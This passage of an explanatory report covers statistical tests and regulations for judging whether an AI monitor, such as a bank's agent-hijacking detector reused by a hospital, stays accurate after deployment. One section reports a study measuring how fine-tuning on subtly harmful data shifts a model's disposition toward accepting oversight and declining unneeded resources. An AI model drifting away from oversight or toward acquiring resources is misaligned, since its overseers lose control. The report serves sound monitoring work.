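A monitor that passes before installation may get worse later. If the hospital runs a separate test every week with a 5% error rate, the chance of at least one false warning in a year is 93%, even if nothing changes. Adding each week's cases to the earlier ones makes the tests overlap, so false warnings accumulate more slowly, but they still do. The Bonferroni correction prevents this, but it makes the tests less sensitive because it ignores the overlap.

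Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, designed a test for this situation. It works with any measure of loss that has fixed limits, such as 0 for a correct answer and 1 for an error:

1. The user names a tolerance and an acceptable chance of ever getting a false warning, such as 5%.
2. Labelled source cases give an upper limit, U, for the average loss in the source.
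3. After each new labelled target case or batch, the test calculates a lower limit, L, for the average loss in the target so far.
4. It raises a warning if L is greater than U plus the tolerance.

The successive values of L form a confidence sequence, a series of limits that all hold at once with a stated probability. The hospital can therefore check after every case for as long as it likes. If the average loss never rises by more than the tolerance, the chance of any warning stays below 5%. This holds even if the hospital's cases keep changing. A user can instead replace U plus the tolerance with a fixed value, for example to warn when accuracy falls below 80%.

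In their simulations, Podkopaev and Ramdas used 1,000 source cases, which put U about 2.5 points above the measured source error. If that error were 10% and the tolerance five points, L would have to exceed 17.5% for the test to raise a warning. The measured target error would have to be even higher, because L lies below it. A lack of warnings is therefore weak evidence that the loss is within the tolerance. The hospital needs a non-inferiority test to justify installing the monitor and a sequential test to catch later harm.

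The researchers also tried the method on a classifier of handwritten digits, with a tolerance of ten points. Of the distortions they tested, only moving the digit within the image was consistently harmful, though it is arguably the mildest to a human eye.

The plain error rate is a bad loss for a hijacking monitor because attacks are so rare. The hospital could instead weight errors by their cost, counting a missed attack ($3,000) as 1 and a false alarm ($1,200) as 0.4. It would again have to label some sessions that raised no alert.

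Averaging over the whole period since installation makes the test slow to detect a late failure. Suppose a monitor has an error rate of 10% for 50 weeks and 25% from then on. With a tolerance of five points, the average doesn't cross the limit of 15% for another 25 weeks, even if every estimate is exact. As a remedy, Podkopaev and Ramdas describe starting a new test at every time step and raising a warning when any of the tests does. This gives up the lifetime limit on false warnings. With a 5% limit for each weekly test, it guarantees only that false warnings come at least 20 weeks apart on average.

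Later work has made such tests more practical. In *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023), the expected delay before a warning is shorter when the loss has risen more. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* keeps the same rule for raising a warning but estimates the loss by prediction-powered inference, so it can give a warning sooner with the same number of human labels. Staff must still label some cases in every round.

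### The Suitability Filter

*Suitability Filter* (Pouget, Yaghini and colleagues, 2025) proposes a method for classifiers that a hospital with no labels might use. The supplier trains a second model on labelled source data to predict whether each of the classifier's answers is correct, using signals such as the classifier's confidence. The second model then estimates the classifier's accuracy on the supplier's test data and on the user's unlabelled data. If a non-inferiority test shows that the estimate for the user is not lower by more than the chosen margin, the filter returns "suitable". Otherwise it returns "inconclusive", which can mean that the classifier is unsuitable or that the sample was too small.

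With the margin set to zero, the researchers ran nearly 29,000 experiments on a classifier that sorted satellite images by land use. In about 8,400 of them, accuracy was more than three percentage points lower on the user's data than on the test data, and the filter never returned "suitable". When accuracy was more than three points higher on the user's data, the filter returned "suitable" over 80% of the time. The experiments provide less evidence than their number suggests, because they reused three trained models and 46 sets of user data in different combinations.

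The guarantee depends on how well the second model estimates accuracy in both places. If it is too optimistic about the user's data, the margin has to shrink:

adjusted margin = margin + overestimate on test data − overestimate on user data

If the margin is five points and the overestimate is one point on the bank's data and four on the hospital's, the adjusted margin is two points. Measuring the hospital overestimate requires labeling a small sample of hospital sessions. Pouget and colleagues recommend doing this periodically, although they did not make the adjustment in their main experiments.

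They also list limits that matter for monitors. The filter covers changes in the inputs but not in the share of bad cases, and it tests average accuracy, which they consider insufficient for safety-critical uses. The filter would also miss a difference in rules, such as the one on night access, if the inputs were the same in both places.

### Bounds on a change in behaviour

A researcher who finds no change can also report the largest change the data don't rule out, so that readers can decide whether they would accept a change of that size. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* does this for changes in a model's dispositions after fine-tuning, meaning stable tendencies such as accepting human oversight or declining resources that a task doesn't require. The model answers 30 questions about each disposition, with each question worded six ways, and is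 scored on how often its answers are acceptable.

For each comparison that finds no change, the paper gives an equivalence bound, the smallest range around zero that contains the 90% confidence interval. Equivalence limits both gains and losses, while non-inferiority limits only losses. One model, Qwen3.5-9B, was trained on medical data, three quarters of which was subtly harmful. When it could reason before answering, its score for declining resources was within three points of that of a version trained only on correct advice. The bound was 4.3 points for a second training run.

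The paper compares these bounds with a reference of five points, which the author treated as "no effect" when planning the experiments. The author acknowledges that the reference was not fixed before the measurements, so the result is weaker evidence than a test against a tolerance set in advance. For some comparisons with another model, Llama 3.1 8B, the data could not rule out a change of five points. Detecting a change that small in the models whose answers vary more would take 50 to 140 questions instead of 30.

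With reasoning switched off, the same Qwen model scored 30 points lower than the version trained on correct advice. The three-point bound was accurate only for the setting where the researcher measured it. A hospital that accepts a monitor should record the model, settings and kinds of session it tested, because a change in any of them can make the result obsolete.

### What official texts require

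Articles 15 and 72 of the European Union's AI Act cover the performance of high-risk AI systems, but neither specifies how far it may fall. Article 15 requires these systems to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy and to perform consistently throughout their lifecycle. Providers must state the accuracy and how they measured it in the instructions for use. Article 72 requires providers to collect and analyse data on how their systems perform after sale.

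The part of the Act that contains Article 15 has new start dates, according to the official text reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). It will apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in Annex III, which include credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by Annex I, which include medical devices. The European Commission must also publish guidance on monitoring plans, with a template, by 2 September 2027. That guidance would be an obvious place for advice on tolerances, though the law doesn't require any.

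The date for Article 72 is less clear. Digital Policy Alert, a tracker of technology laws, lists the article's duties as applying to some Annex I products from 2 August 2026. The amendment postpones the rules that define a high-risk system but not Article 72 itself, so it is hard to say which systems the article covers until those rules apply.

US banking regulators have moved away from detailed rules. On 17 April 2026, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) replaced guidance from 2011. It is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, one of the three regulators involved, said that the new guidance contains no enforceable standards or prescriptive requirements (Reg Report, *Banking regulators revise model risk management guidance, rescind previous*, 2026). It therefore gives banks no binding limit on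 a monitor's loss.

The guidance also excludes generative and agentic AI but covers other AI models, according to the consultancy Patomak's *Banking Regulators Replace Comprehensive Model Risk Management Guidance with Risk-Based Approach*. On that reading, it would not cover the bank's AI agent but could cover a trained classifier that watches the agent. It presumably would not cover a prompted monitor, which is itself a generative model.

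For medical devices, the US Food and Drug Administration comes closest to asking for a tolerance. Its guidance on predetermined change control plans, finalised in December 2024, is for manufacturers that want advance permission to update an AI-enabled device. The agency asks them to specify how they will test each update and what results they will accept. Each manufacturer proposes its own numbers for the agency to review, so there is no common percentage. The guidance covers planned changes to a device, and a monitor that a hospital borrows from a bank may not be a medical device.

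The 2023 version of the US Defense Department's Directive 3000.09 on autonomous weapons requires realistic testing before a system is used. If the system is changed later, testers must check that critical safety features have not degraded. The directive doesn't give a percentage for acceptable loss of performance either, so in all these fields the organisation that builds or uses a system has to propose a figure and defend it.

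### Credit scoring's stability index

Lenders do have widely used numbers for drift. The population stability index compares how applicants' scores are distributed now with how they were distributed when the lender built its scoring model. The lender divides the scores into bands, often ten, and calculates

index = Σ (new share − old share) × ln(new share / old share)

where the sum covers all the bands. By convention, a value below 0.1 means little change, a value from 0.1 to 0.25 calls for investigation, and a higher one signals a major shift. The cut-offs appear in credit-scoring textbooks such as Edward Lewis's *An Introduction to Credit Scoring*, from the early 1990s, and Naeem Siddiqi's *Credit Risk Scorecards* (2006). They are rules of thumb and don't come from a calculation of how much a lender would lose.

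In the earlier example of session lengths at the bank, the share of sessions that ended within a minute fell from 70% to 50%. With two bands, the index is

(0.5 − 0.7) × ln(0.5 / 0.7) + (0.5 − 0.3) × ln(0.5 / 0.3) = 0.17

The bank should therefore investigate. Unlike a p-value, the index measures the size of a change, so a large bank won't get an alert for a trivial difference just because it has many cases.

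Small samples cause the opposite problem. Even if nothing has changed, the index with ten bands averages about 9 × (1/n + 1/m), where n and m are the numbers of old and new sessions. With 4,000 old sessions, the average is about 0.01 for 1,000 new sessions and about 0.18 for 50. If a small clinic used the bank's cut-offs, its index would therefore exceed 0.1 by chance in most weeks.

The index also doesn't measure whether the scores are right. When the bank forbids night access and the hospital allows it, the index for time of access is zero, yet the bank's rule is wrong about 20% of the hospital's accesses. When both define improper access the same way but night accesses rise from 2% of the total at the bank to 35% at the hospital, the index is 1.08, more than four times the upper cut-off of 0.25. A monitor that uses only the time would fail there, but one that had correctly learned to use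 duty rosters and patient assignments might work as well as before. The index would be the same for both. Before using 0.25 as a tolerance, a lender or hospital would have to show, with its own labelled cases, how much performance the monitor loses at that value.
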